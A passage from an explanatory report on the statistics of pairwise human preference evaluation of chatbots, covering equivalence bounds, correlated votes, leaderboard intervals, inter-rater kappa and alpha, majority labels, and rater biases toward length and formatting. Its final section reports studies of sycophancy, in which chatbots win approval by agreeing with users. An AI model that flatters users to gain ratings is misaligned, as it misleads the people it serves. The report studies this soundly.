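| 10,000 | 52% | 51.2–52.8% | A is better, but by a negligible amount |
| 1,000 | 60% | 57.5–62.5% | A is better by more than a negligible amount |

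Choosing the bounds requires judging how large a difference would matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends basing them on the smallest effect that would be worthwhile and specifying them beforehand. Otherwise a firm could look at its result and pick bounds just wide enough to contain it. The firm should also say whether the bounds apply to decisive judgements or to all votes. If two chatbots tie on 900 prompts out of 1,000 and split the rest 60 to 40, one wins 60 percent of the decisive judgements but only 20 more prompts than the other. A firm choosing the cheaper chatbot may accept that difference.

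Showing that two models are equivalent takes many judgements. For bounds of 45 and 55 percent, 90 percent power requires about 1,080 decisive judgements if the models are exactly equal, and halving the distance from 50 percent to the bounds quadruples that number. If the true share is 52 percent, the original bounds require about 2,400 judgements, because the result is closer to one of them.

Developers often skip this step. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had stated in advance how large a difference would count as negligible. These claims concerned benchmark scores, but the same reasoning applies to votes. (Singh's planning formula gives figures that are too low. Both one-sided tests have to succeed, so at a true difference of zero the power is about 60 percent, not the stated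 80.)

Singh also shows that similar averages can hide large differences. Two compressed versions of the same model scored within 0.6 percentage points of each other on a set of maths problems, yet on 17.7 percent of the problems only one of them was right. Likewise, a 50 percent share of wins doesn't show that users would find two chatbots interchangeable, because one could win every comparison on poetry and lose every one on code.

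### Repeated votes by the same rater

The calculations so far treat every judgement as independent, but a rater who likes long replies will bring that taste to every pair. Fifty votes from one person therefore contain less information than one vote each from 50 people. If every rater casts m votes and the correlation between two votes by the same rater is ρ (rho), then n votes are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

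independent ones. With 15 raters, 50 votes each and a correlation of only 0.05, the 750 votes are worth about 217.

Lee found almost no dependence between votes on the same prompt. This is unsurprising because almost no prompt appeared twice for the same pair of models, and the result does not apply to repeated votes by the same person. Bakshi and colleagues found that arena results varied more than they would if votes were independent. The variance was 1.71 times the expected figure in the larger dataset and 1.13 times in a newer one, though some of the excess may come from the poor fit of the Bradley–Terry model.

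Dependence matters for confidence intervals too. A common way to calculate them is the bootstrap, in which the analyst draws a new dataset of the same size from the real votes, with some votes appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the ratings. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95 percent of each model's ratings is its interval.

Resampling individual votes to calculate intervals is only appropriate if the votes are independent. *WorldJen* (2026), a comparison of video models, resampled 2,696 votes, but only seven people had cast them, and three of the seven had cast 61 percent. Its intervals are probably too narrow as a guide to what other people would prefer.

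The solution is to resample whole groups of related votes. *DiRAFT* (2026), a study of synthetic financial transcripts, had two annotators judge every pair. It kept the two judgements of each pair together and didn't treat its 200 judgements as independent. *Video2World* (2026) had three raters and resampled whole source videos, with all the judgements on each. It states that its intervals hold only for those three raters. To generalise to other people, an analyst has to resample raters as well, which requires a reasonable number of them. *CoArena* (2026), which describes an arena for AI agents, groups votes by judge and publishes no interval if there are too few judges to estimate one. In its example, 211 votes on five agents would get intervals if they came from 211 people, but not if they came from three.

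### Intervals on a leaderboard

If two models are compared only with each other, the 95 percent interval for the gap between their ratings after n votes extends at least 681/√n points in each direction, according to *CoArena*. That is 68 points after 100 votes and 22 after 1,000. Arena used to calculate its intervals with the bootstrap, but LMArena's published code uses a faster, direct formula.

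In one snapshot of Arena's text leaderboard, the top model had a rating of 1,526 ± 10 based on 4,273 votes, and the second had 1,522 ± 5 based on 20,779. On the version of the leaderboard without ties, the top model had 3,309 votes and its interval widened to ± 13.

Arena uses these intervals to calculate each model's rank spread, which runs from the best to the worst rank the model could plausibly have. The worst rank is one more than the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of the model's own. The top model's interval began at 1,516. The second and third models' intervals reached 1,527 and 1,517, but the fourth's reached only 1,513, so the top model's rank spread was 1 to 3.

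Arena cautiously treats models with overlapping rank spreads as tied. The second and third models were 11 points apart, with intervals of ± 5 and ± 6. If their errors are independent, the interval for the gap is about ± 8, so the second model was probably better even though the rank spreads overlap. For choosing between two particular models, the interval of the difference is more useful than two separate intervals.

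### How few votes can change first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two moved first place from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the version in second place had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Upsets like these have a large effect on a Bradley–Terry rating because the formula gives them a low probability.

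In other arenas, changing the leader took more removals, but still very few: 18 of 10,501 votes for websites, 28 of 29,845 for image understanding and 61 of 24,469 for search. The human votes on MT-Bench were the most robust, since 92 of 3,355 had to be removed. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert raters and carefully designed questions explain this. But they also found that rankings are more robust when the models' scores are further apart, and MT-Bench had only six models, so its leader may have had a clearer lead.

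The search deliberately picks the most damaging votes to remove, and losing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The result therefore mostly shows that the top two models were almost tied, not that the whole ranking is arbitrary. In the same check on a ranking of basketball teams, removing only 17 of 109,892 games changed first place. Confidence intervals don't completely solve the problem, because in some arenas a model whose interval put it alone in first place lost that status after a few removals.

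Organisers can run this check before publishing and read the votes it finds. An AI judge rated both decisive Chatbot Arena votes as untypical of what users would prefer, but an unusual preference can be sincere, so that isn't a good reason to delete them. If first place depends on a handful of valid votes, the organiser should keep them and report a tie for first.

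## Measuring whether raters agree

An organiser can test the reliability of judgements by giving the same pairs of outputs to two raters who can't see each other's answers. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of pairs on which both give the same answer. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs and can choose A, B or a tie:

| | Second rater: A | Second rater: B | Second rater: tie | Total |
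|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: A | 30 | 4 | 7 | 41 |
| First rater: B | 4 | 25 | 6 | 35 |
| First rater: tie | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Total | 40 | 35 | 25 | 100 |

The two raters gave the same answer on 67 of the 100 pairs (30 for A, 25 for B and 12 ties), so raw agreement is 67 percent. They chose opposite winners on 8 pairs, and on the other 25 only one of them declared a tie.

Raw agreement depends on how many answers the raters can choose from. Two people who choose at random will agree about half the time with two options and a third of the time with three. Agreement of 67 percent is therefore more impressive when raters can declare a tie than when they must pick a winner.

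### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, compares raw agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater answered at random but gave each answer as often as they actually did. The first rater chose A 41 percent of the time and the second 40 percent, so by chance both would choose A on 16.4 percent of pairs (0.41 × 0.40). Both would choose B on 12.25 percent and declare a tie on 6 percent. The total, pₑ, is 34.65 percent, so kappa is (0.67 − 0.3465) / (1 − 0.3465), or 0.50, which is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

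Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, extends chance-corrected agreement to more than two raters. If three people answer A, A and B, one of the three pairs of raters agrees, so agreement on that item is one third. The analyst averages this figure over all items and corrects it for the agreement expected by chance, given the overall share of each answer.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

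α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It copes with missing answers, and the analyst can count some disagreements as worse than others.

| Measure | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Always worth reporting, along with the possible answers |
| Cohen's kappa | The same two raters judged every item |
| Fleiss' kappa | Every item has the same number of judgements, possibly from different people |
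| Krippendorff's alpha | The number of judgements varies, or some disagreements are worse than others |

For the 100 pairs above, all three coefficients are about 0.50. Most arena pairs have only one judge, so an arena's operator must show some of the pairs to other raters before calculating any of these figures.

### How ties change the result

Many researchers drop every pair on which at least one rater declared a tie. In the example, this leaves 63 pairs. The raters agree on 55 of them, so raw agreement rises to 87 percent and kappa to 0.74, even though the raters' answers haven't changed.

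A compromise is to keep the ties but count half a disagreement when one rater calls a tie and the other picks a winner. The 8 pairs with opposite winners count in full and the 25 tie-against-winner pairs count as 12.5, which makes 20.5 disagreements. By chance, we would expect 28.35 pairs with opposite winners and 37 tie-against-winner pairs, which makes 46.85 disagreements with the same weights. The weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 20.5/46.85, or 0.56. Some studies use quadratic weights, which count a tie against a winner as a quarter of a disagreement and give 0.62.

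| Treatment of ties | Pairs | Raw or weighted agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie is a separate answer | 100 | 67.0% | 0.50 |
| Tie against winner is half a disagreement | 100 | 79.5% | 0.56 |
| Tie against winner is a quarter of a disagreement | 100 | 85.8% | 0.62 |
| Pairs with a tie dropped | 63 | 87.3% | 0.74 |

Weighting assumes that a tie lies midway between a win for A and a win for B. The ordered scale that Maia Polo and colleagues use assumes only that a tie lies somewhere between the two. Both assumptions are reasonable if "tie" means that the outputs seemed equally good, but less reasonable if the rater couldn't understand either output.

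The figure without ties measures only how often two raters pick the same winner when both pick one, and those pairs are probably easier to judge. To find out whether another rater would repeat a decisive judgement, it is better to use all 76 pairs on which the first rater named a winner. The second rater named the same winner on 72 percent of them, declared a tie on 17 percent and named the other output on 11 percent. It is best to publish the full table, because readers can calculate all of these figures from it.

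### When one answer dominates

Kappa can be very low even when raters almost always agree. Suppose two raters compare a strong model with a weak one on 100 prompts, without ties. They both choose the strong model on 90 prompts, and on the other 10 they disagree, with each rater choosing the weak model 5 times. Raw agreement is 90 percent. But each rater chose the strong model 95 percent of the time, so chance would produce 90.5 percent agreement, and kappa is slightly below zero. If the models had been equally good and the raters had agreed on 45 wins for each, the same 90 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

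In *PairPref* (2026), a study of when chatbots should use what they remember about a user, two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of test situations met the study's requirements. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5 percent of the pairs, but kappa was exactly 0.

With only one rejection, the data can't show whether the annotators would recognise the same bad pairs, which is what kappa measures here, so this result doesn't mean they were careless. It makes sense to report raw agreement as well, as *Play Favorites* (2025) did for a set of heavily skewed quality ratings on which all three annotators agreed 81 percent of the time. To find out whether raters spot the exceptions, an organiser has to include more of them.

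Verbal labels for kappa hide these differences. The most common set comes from the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who in 1977 called values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher values "almost perfect". They admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) describes its kappa of 0.71 as substantial "under the Landis–Koch convention". *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) takes 0.60 as the threshold for "strong" agreement and cites a 2012 guide by Mary McHugh, although McHugh's table calls values from 0.60 to 0.79 "moderate".

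In the worked example, dropping the ties turns "moderate" agreement into "substantial" agreement. Whether 0.50 is acceptable depends on the purpose. It may be enough for a ranking based on thousands of votes, but it is more worrying if one rater's answer decides whether a reply enters the training data.

### Published figures for general text

OpenAI's study of machine-written summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), left out comparisons in which anyone expressed indifference, so chance agreement was 50 percent. Its paid raters agreed with one another 72 percent of the time. Agreement ranged from about 65 percent, when the least skilled raters compared two summaries by the same model, to about 85 percent, when the most skilled raters compared a machine summary with a reference summary. Researchers can therefore raise their agreement figure by choosing pairs that differ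 more in quality.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports agreement of 72.6 percent among the contractors who produced the training data and 77.3 percent among a separate group. The contractors ranked several replies at once, and OpenAI encouraged them to give replies of similar quality the same rank. The paper gives no rule for counting these ties, so it isn't clear whether 72.6 percent is better or worse than the 72 percent for summaries. OpenAI had chosen the training contractors partly for their agreement with its researchers, but the separate group, which it had not screened, agreed more.

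*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced MT-Bench, is a good example to follow because it reports agreement with and without ties. Its 58 raters, mostly graduate students, had instructions to use the tie button sparingly. When ties counted as a separate answer, two raters agreed on 63 percent of first replies and 67 percent of replies to a follow-up question. Without ties, agreement was 81 and 82 percent. Dropping the ties removed about a third of the votes, much as in the worked example.

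Chiang and colleagues compared arena votes with the verdicts of two experts, who were graduate students at Berkeley. The experts spent three to five minutes on each pair and checked facts with a search engine. All the pairs set GPT-4-Turbo against one of two weaker models. The paper gives no tie rule with its agreement figures, but it also reports how often each judge preferred GPT-4-Turbo, which makes it possible to estimate kappa on the assumption that there were no ties:

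| Opponent and judges | Raw agreement | Chance level without ties | Kappa without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B: crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% | −0.07 |
| Llama-2-13B: crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% | 0.18 |
| Llama-2-13B: the two experts | 89.8% | 79.1% | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo: crowd and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo: crowd and expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% | 0.42 |
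| GPT-3.5-Turbo: the two experts | 79.4% | 75.6% | 0.16 |

These estimates are rough, because any ties in the data would lower the chance level and raise kappa. They still show that agreement of 72 to 83 percent between crowd and experts is weaker evidence than it looks. Every judge preferred GPT-4-Turbo at least 76 percent of the time, so they would often agree by chance. The comparison does show that the crowd and the experts rank the models in the same order, but it gives much less evidence about whether they would identify the same prompts as ones where the weaker model did better.

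Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between experts to prompts without a single right answer. For example, GPT-4-Turbo answered a biology question with only the correct option, while Llama explained the answer, and either could be the better reply. Chiang and colleagues attribute the gap between crowd and experts mainly to users who overlooked factual errors. This explanation fits the Llama results better than the GPT-3.5 results, where the second expert agreed more with the crowd than with the other expert.

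*HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, had four people judge each pair of outputs. On average, one person's answer matched the others' 67.0 percent of the time, ranging from 59.5 to 74.3 percent across 11 kinds of task. These figures also come without a rule for how ties were counted.

Agreement varies just as widely in more recent studies. People chose the more persuasive of two arguments in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), compared dementia-care conversations in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), and followed a protocol for comparing answers on four specific points in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026).

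| Study | Ties | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | No rule given, but apparently few or none | 56.0% | α = 0.118 |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | Three preference labels | – | Fleiss' κ = 0.52, α = 0.59 |
| *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* | Two kinds of tie | About 78% | Fleiss' κ = 0.71 |

Some of this information has to be calculated. For persuasiveness, raw agreement of 56.0 percent and an alpha of 0.118 imply a chance level of 50 percent, which is what two equally common answers would produce, so ties can't have affected these figures much. In the dementia study, Fleiss' kappa and alpha would have been almost identical if both had treated every disagreement alike. Alpha was higher, which suggests that it gave partial credit when one rater chose a tie and another chose a winner, as the weighted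 kappa did in the worked example. The 78 percent in the last row follows from the statement that all three raters agreed on 70 of 100 items and gave three different answers on 5.

The raters with the most specific instructions agreed most, and those who judged persuasiveness agreed least. But the studies also differ in who the raters were and in how much the outputs differed in quality, so the criteria may explain only part of the variation in agreement.

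### Raters who disagree with themselves

Two raters can also disagree because one of them would have answered differently on another day. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* measured this by having ten participants judge a total of 75 pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 68.0 percent of cases. The rate was 73.9 percent when they had first called their choice "much better" and 58.6 percent when they had called it "slightly better", so the paper used only the "much better" judgements to test its models. With 75 repeats, though, the true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere between 57 and 77 percent, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

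Raters' consistency with themselves limits how much agreement an organiser can expect between them. Suppose every rater has a definite preference on each pair but expresses it correctly only 80 percent of the time. A rater who judges the same pair twice will then give the same answer 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of the time, and two raters with the same preferences will agree equally often. Agreement of about 70 percent between raters therefore doesn't show that their tastes differ, unless each rater repeats their own answers much more often than that.

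Clear rules seem to help raters judge consistently. In *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence* (2024), raters compared annotations that recorded which things in a text affect which others. They had explicit guidelines, such as preferring annotations that put cause and effect in the right places, and they were 90.5 percent consistent with themselves. Their task also had more clearly better and worse answers than a choice between two pleasant letters.

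A changed answer can also mean that the rater has learned something. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one person scored images again after six months, and the weighted kappa between the two rounds was 0.54. Most scores moved by only one step. The researchers found that the person had become more sensitive to errors in how the images represented people, so the later scores may have been better.

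*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes monitoring paid raters by repeating some pairs and checking whether each rater makes the same choice again. Comparing a rater with an expert can make a difference in taste look like poor work, and comparing raters with themselves avoids this. The employer should swap the two sides on the repeat, because otherwise a rater who always clicks the left button will appear perfectly consistent. Even with the swap, a rater who always picks the longer reply without reading it will pass.

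#### Cycles

Researchers can also check a rater's consistency without repeating any pairs. A rater who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. If the rater prefers C to A instead, the three answers form a cycle, and no ranking of the outputs can match all of them. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) recommends counting cycles rather than using raters' time on repeated pairs, because every judgement then adds new information.

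Looking for cycles, where a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, is a weak check on the rater. Someone who picks at random produces a cycle in only a quarter of sets of three, because only two of the eight possible combinations of answers are cycles. If a rater has a fixed ranking and reports it correctly with probability q on each pair, the chance of a cycle is q(1 − q). That is 16 percent for a rater who is right 80 percent of the time, so an organiser needs dozens of sets of three to tell this rater from one who picks at random.

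A careful rater can also produce a cycle by changing criteria between comparisons, for example by preferring letter A to letter B because it is more polite, B to C because it is shorter, and C to A because it is more accurate. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* gives a similar example with grammar and fluency, and therefore limits the test to tasks in which raters apply the same criterion throughout. With ties, a rater can sensibly call A and B equal, call B and C equal and still prefer A to C, if two differences too small to notice add up to a noticeable one.

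The format of a study determines whether cycles can appear. InstructGPT's contractors ranked all the replies to each prompt, so the pairs derived from those rankings contain no cycles, however uncertain the contractors were. Arena users see only two replies to each prompt, so they can't produce a cycle either.

### Why raters disagree

Disagreement can come from careless rating, unclear instructions or real differences in taste. Some raters may also have no preference. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier version of their study of forced choice, describe a similar division mathematically. They start with the answers that raters would consider reasonable if they worked carefully. Lapses of attention change some of these answers, and forced choice then hides others. Repeated pairs and check items help to tell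 some of the causes apart:

| Cause | Same answer on a repeat? | Passes check items? | What the organiser can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless rating | Often not | Often not | Retrain or remove the rater |
| No real preference | Often not | Yes | Allow ties |
| Unclear instructions | Usually, because each rater keeps to one reading | Usually | Define the criterion |
| Difference in taste | Usually, if the preference is strong | Yes | Report the split |

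#### Careless rating and missing preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers often train chatbots on raters' answers that don't express a preference. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way of training chatbots on human judgements. Their evidence comes from scores for single items, not from pairs. In one dataset, they found 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

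The researchers classified 57 percent of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", meaning that the content gave people nothing to have a preference about. They attributed another 32 percent to preferences that people make up on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive. The researchers selected only inconsistent scores, so these percentages don't show how common either category is among all scores. The classification also rests on their reading of the content, since nobody asked the raters for their reasons.

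Removing inconsistent raters can change the results. In a second dataset, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were, and leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent half gave scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the result towards leniency. But part of the link may be an artefact, since someone who scores nearly every dangerous prompt at 100 will look consistent because the scale goes no higher. Filtering could then remove people with moderate views along with careless ones.

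#### Unclear instructions

Raters who understand "helpful" differently can each be perfectly consistent, so showing them the same pairs again won't reveal the difference, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out. The organiser has to ask raters how they understood the question.

Raters also differ in how readily they declare a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of the visual appeal of images, individual tie rates ranged from 0 to 25.7 percent. Raters who declared more ties agreed less with the group. The researchers suggest that too many ties hide real differences in quality. Equally, raters may have seen the same differences but disagreed about how small a difference must be to count as a tie. Instructions with a few examples of ties would reduce this disagreement.

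#### Differences in taste

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged every pair of replies. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, who could choose a tie, a slight preference or a significant preference. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each, who scored each reply from 1 to 5. The researchers took the difference between the scores as the preference.

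*Diverging Preferences* classed a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which reply was better, unless all the answers were ties or slight preferences. In MultiPref, 39 percent of pairs diverged, compared with 24 percent in HelpSteer2. Agreement was low in both datasets, with kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, even though the quadratic weights counted a tie as the middle of the scale. The usual public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the samples with the most disagreement, so it shows less conflict than the raters produced.

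To find the causes, the researchers read samples of diverging pairs and assigned each one or more explanations:

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Technical difficulty of the reply | 10% | 10% |

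Refusals accounted for much of the remaining disagreement between raters in MultiPref. They sometimes disagreed about whether a chatbot should have refused a request, or about which of two refusals was better.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes. The samples make this plausible but don't prove it. Most pairs of replies differ in length, so raters who disagree about a pair may not be disagreeing about length. Three of the researchers independently labelled the causes of disagreement for some of the same pairs, and they agreed only moderately, with a kappa of just under 0.6. A stronger test would have the same raters judge the pairs again. If people who prefer short replies still prefer them a week later, the difference is one of taste, but if their answers change, at least some of the disagreement was noise.

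### What majority voting does to a split panel

Many organisers have three or more people judge each pair and keep only the majority answer. This works well when there is a correct answer and raters make independent mistakes. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the most common answer of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. Independent mistakes would explain that gain. If raters and researchers each recognised the better summary 83 percent of the time, two people would agree on about 72 percent of pairs, and the majority of three raters would agree with a researcher on about 78 percent.

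Majority voting can appear to improve agreement only because of how agreement is calculated. In the MT-Bench study, individual experts agreed with the majority on 81 percent of first replies, while two experts agreed with each other on 63 percent. But each expert's own vote appears to count towards the majority. If two people disagree, the study counts each as half agreeing with the majority, and if three people answer A, A and B, two of the three match it. In both cases, agreement of p between individuals becomes (1 + p)/2 with the majority. For 63 percent, this gives 81.5 percent, so the higher figure adds no evidence that the majority is right. Comparing each rater with the majority of the others avoids this problem.

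When people have different tastes, a bigger panel makes the majority label more certain but doesn't increase the share of users who agree with it. Suppose 60 percent of users prefer a short reply and 40 percent a detailed one. The majority of a random panel will choose the short reply about 65 percent of the time with three raters and about 98 percent of the time with 101. A developer who sees only the majority label can't tell that 40 percent of users prefer the other reply.

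Zhang and colleagues tested what reward models learn from labels like these by training one on combined HelpSteer2 scores and measuring how far apart it rated the two replies in a pair. The average gap was 1.57 points on pairs where no rater had rejected the majority's choice. It was 1.22 on diverging pairs, 1.34 where raters had strong preferences on opposite sides, and 0.86 on pairs that most raters had called a tie. The reward model thus scored pairs with strong opposing preferences more like clear wins than like ties, so a chatbot trained with it would learn to satisfy one side.

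Training reward models on every individual judgement instead of the majority label made their predictions less extreme, but they still didn't separate contested pairs from agreed ones well. Zhang and colleagues did better with a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply, so it can represent a reply that some people love and others dislike. It scored 0.16 higher than standard reward models at telling the two kinds of pair apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

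Majority labels can form a cycle even when every rater is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three replies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The 18th-century mathematician Condorcet discovered this problem in elections. An analyst who sees only the majority labels might wrongly blame the cycle on careless raters.

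Organisers can avoid most of these problems by storing every rater's answer. Someone who needs a single label can still calculate one, and can treat a pair on which raters split two to two differently from one on which all four agreed.

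## What raters reward besides quality

Raters can agree and still all be wrong, so researchers have to compare votes with an outside standard to know whether the votes reflect quality.

### Testing votes against an outside standard

One way to test raters is to give them pairs in which the researcher already knows which output is better, such as a correct answer and a copy with a planted mistake. For work without a single correct answer, the researcher can produce outputs of different quality on purpose. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to do excellent, good or intermediate work on 30 legal tasks, and recruited 51 practising lawyers to judge the results. When comparing two outputs, the lawyers preferred the one with the higher intended quality 66.9 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. When they scored outputs one at a time against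 a checklist, the scores favoured the higher level only 54.2 percent of the time, and each judgement took more than twice as long. Some of the lawyers' apparent mistakes may have been fair judgements, because instructions to do excellent work don't always produce a better output than instructions to do good work.

Another test is to have experts rate the outputs. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) studied a platform on which clinicians choose between two AI answers to a medical question and also rate both for safety and accuracy. In about 5,170 comparisons with complete data, the clinicians chose the answer they rated less safe 4.0 percent of the time and the one they rated less accurate 2.1 percent of the time.

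In another 42 percent of comparisons, the clinicians had rated both answers equally safe. Elhassan and colleagues add these to the 4 percent and report that 46 percent of votes carry no positive safety signal. The combined figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because a choice between two equally safe answers has to rest on something other than safety. But the 4 percent isn't very reassuring, because the same person gave the vote and the ratings, and a clinician who overlooks a dangerous dose when voting will also overlook it when rating. It is better to have a second expert check the answers without seeing the votes.

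A researcher can also wait and see which output proves useful. The real test of the tenant's letter about the broken boiler is whether the landlord repairs it, but that also depends on the landlord. Yang and colleagues decided against using court results as their standard for a similar reason, since bad facts or clear law can decide a case regardless of how good the brief is. Waiting to see what proves useful works better when the result follows directly from the output, as with instructions for fixing a printer.

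### Length and formatting

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the better documents were usually longer. To separate quality from length, the researchers generated new versions of the weaker documents that were longer than the excellent ones, and had returning lawyers judge 300 of these reversed pairs. Support for the excellent documents fell substantially. If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, about 66 percent of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. Applied to the overall result, this would mean that lawyers would choose the better of two equally long documents only about 56 percent of the time. The preference for longer documents may not be entirely bias, since a longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions.

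The most detailed evidence on ordinary users comes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 decisive votes there on replies in French. It estimated how much each feature of a reply affected the odds of winning, holding the other features and the identity of the models fixed. The table compares replies that differ by one standard deviation on a given feature, which is roughly a typical difference. The last column converts the odds into a win rate between two otherwise evenly matched models.

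| Reply has more | Change in odds of winning | Win rate in an even match |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Headings | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| Emoji | +3.3% | 50.8% |
| List items | +1.7% (not significant) | 50.4% |

These effects hardly matter for a single vote, but they shift the rating of a model that writes the same way every time. An 11 percent increase in the odds of winning raises a model's rating by about 18 points, which is more than the gap between many adjacent models on a leaderboard.

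The features also tend to occur together, so the figure for each depends on which others are included in the calculation. The figure for bold text was 27 percent when Zilinskas and colleagues considered it alone, and 19 percent when they included other kinds of formatting. Length mattered far more among short replies (+44.6 percent) than among long ones (+6.3 percent), which suggests that users dislike terse answers more than they like long ones.

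Bold text was worth 15.8 percent when users voted after one prompt, but only 3.1 percent when they had sent several. People may rely less on appearance once they have read more, or the users who chose to continue may have been more careful readers from the start.

### Confident tone

Confident wording can hide mistakes. In an early experiment, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*) gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300. The crowdworkers missed errors in general, but missed more in assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers given no instruction about tone, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers were testing their own hypothesis, so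 an independent fact-check would have been stronger evidence.

Hosking and colleagues also looked at how much different errors affect people's overall ratings. One group of crowdworkers scored answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they liked, and another group marked ten kinds of error in the same answers. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Similarly, *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that raters rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained bad grammar.

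Asking about accuracy separately may not solve the problem. In *Style Over Substance*, judging several qualities separately improved the verdicts of AI judges but did not significantly improve those of crowdworkers. Hosking and colleagues found a likely reason when they deliberately showed some answers with the wrong prompt. Crowdworkers marked these answers as less factual, although an irrelevant answer can still be true. Their general impression of an answer had apparently affected their judgement of its accuracy. A separate question about accuracy helps only if the rater is able and willing to check the facts.

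### Agreement with the user

Chatbots can also win approval by taking the user's side, which researchers call sycophancy. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies about 9 percent higher in quality than other replies and trusted the sycophantic model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one got 54.6 percent of the choices, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

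Raters don't always prefer more flattery. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested replies ranging from critical to extremely flattering. Quality ratings were higher for neutral or affirming replies than for critical ones, but fell when the replies became sycophantic. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an ordinary chatbot got the highest average ratings for satisfaction (4.41) and trust (4.26), while one designed to be objective got 3.76 and 3.73. Bluntness therefore seems to lower approval of a chatbot more reliably than heavy flattery raises it.

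None of these studies used blind votes on pairs of replies, and several concerned opinions or personal conflicts. Sycophancy probably matters less when someone asks for a spreadsheet formula, because there is no opinion to agree with.

### How style control works

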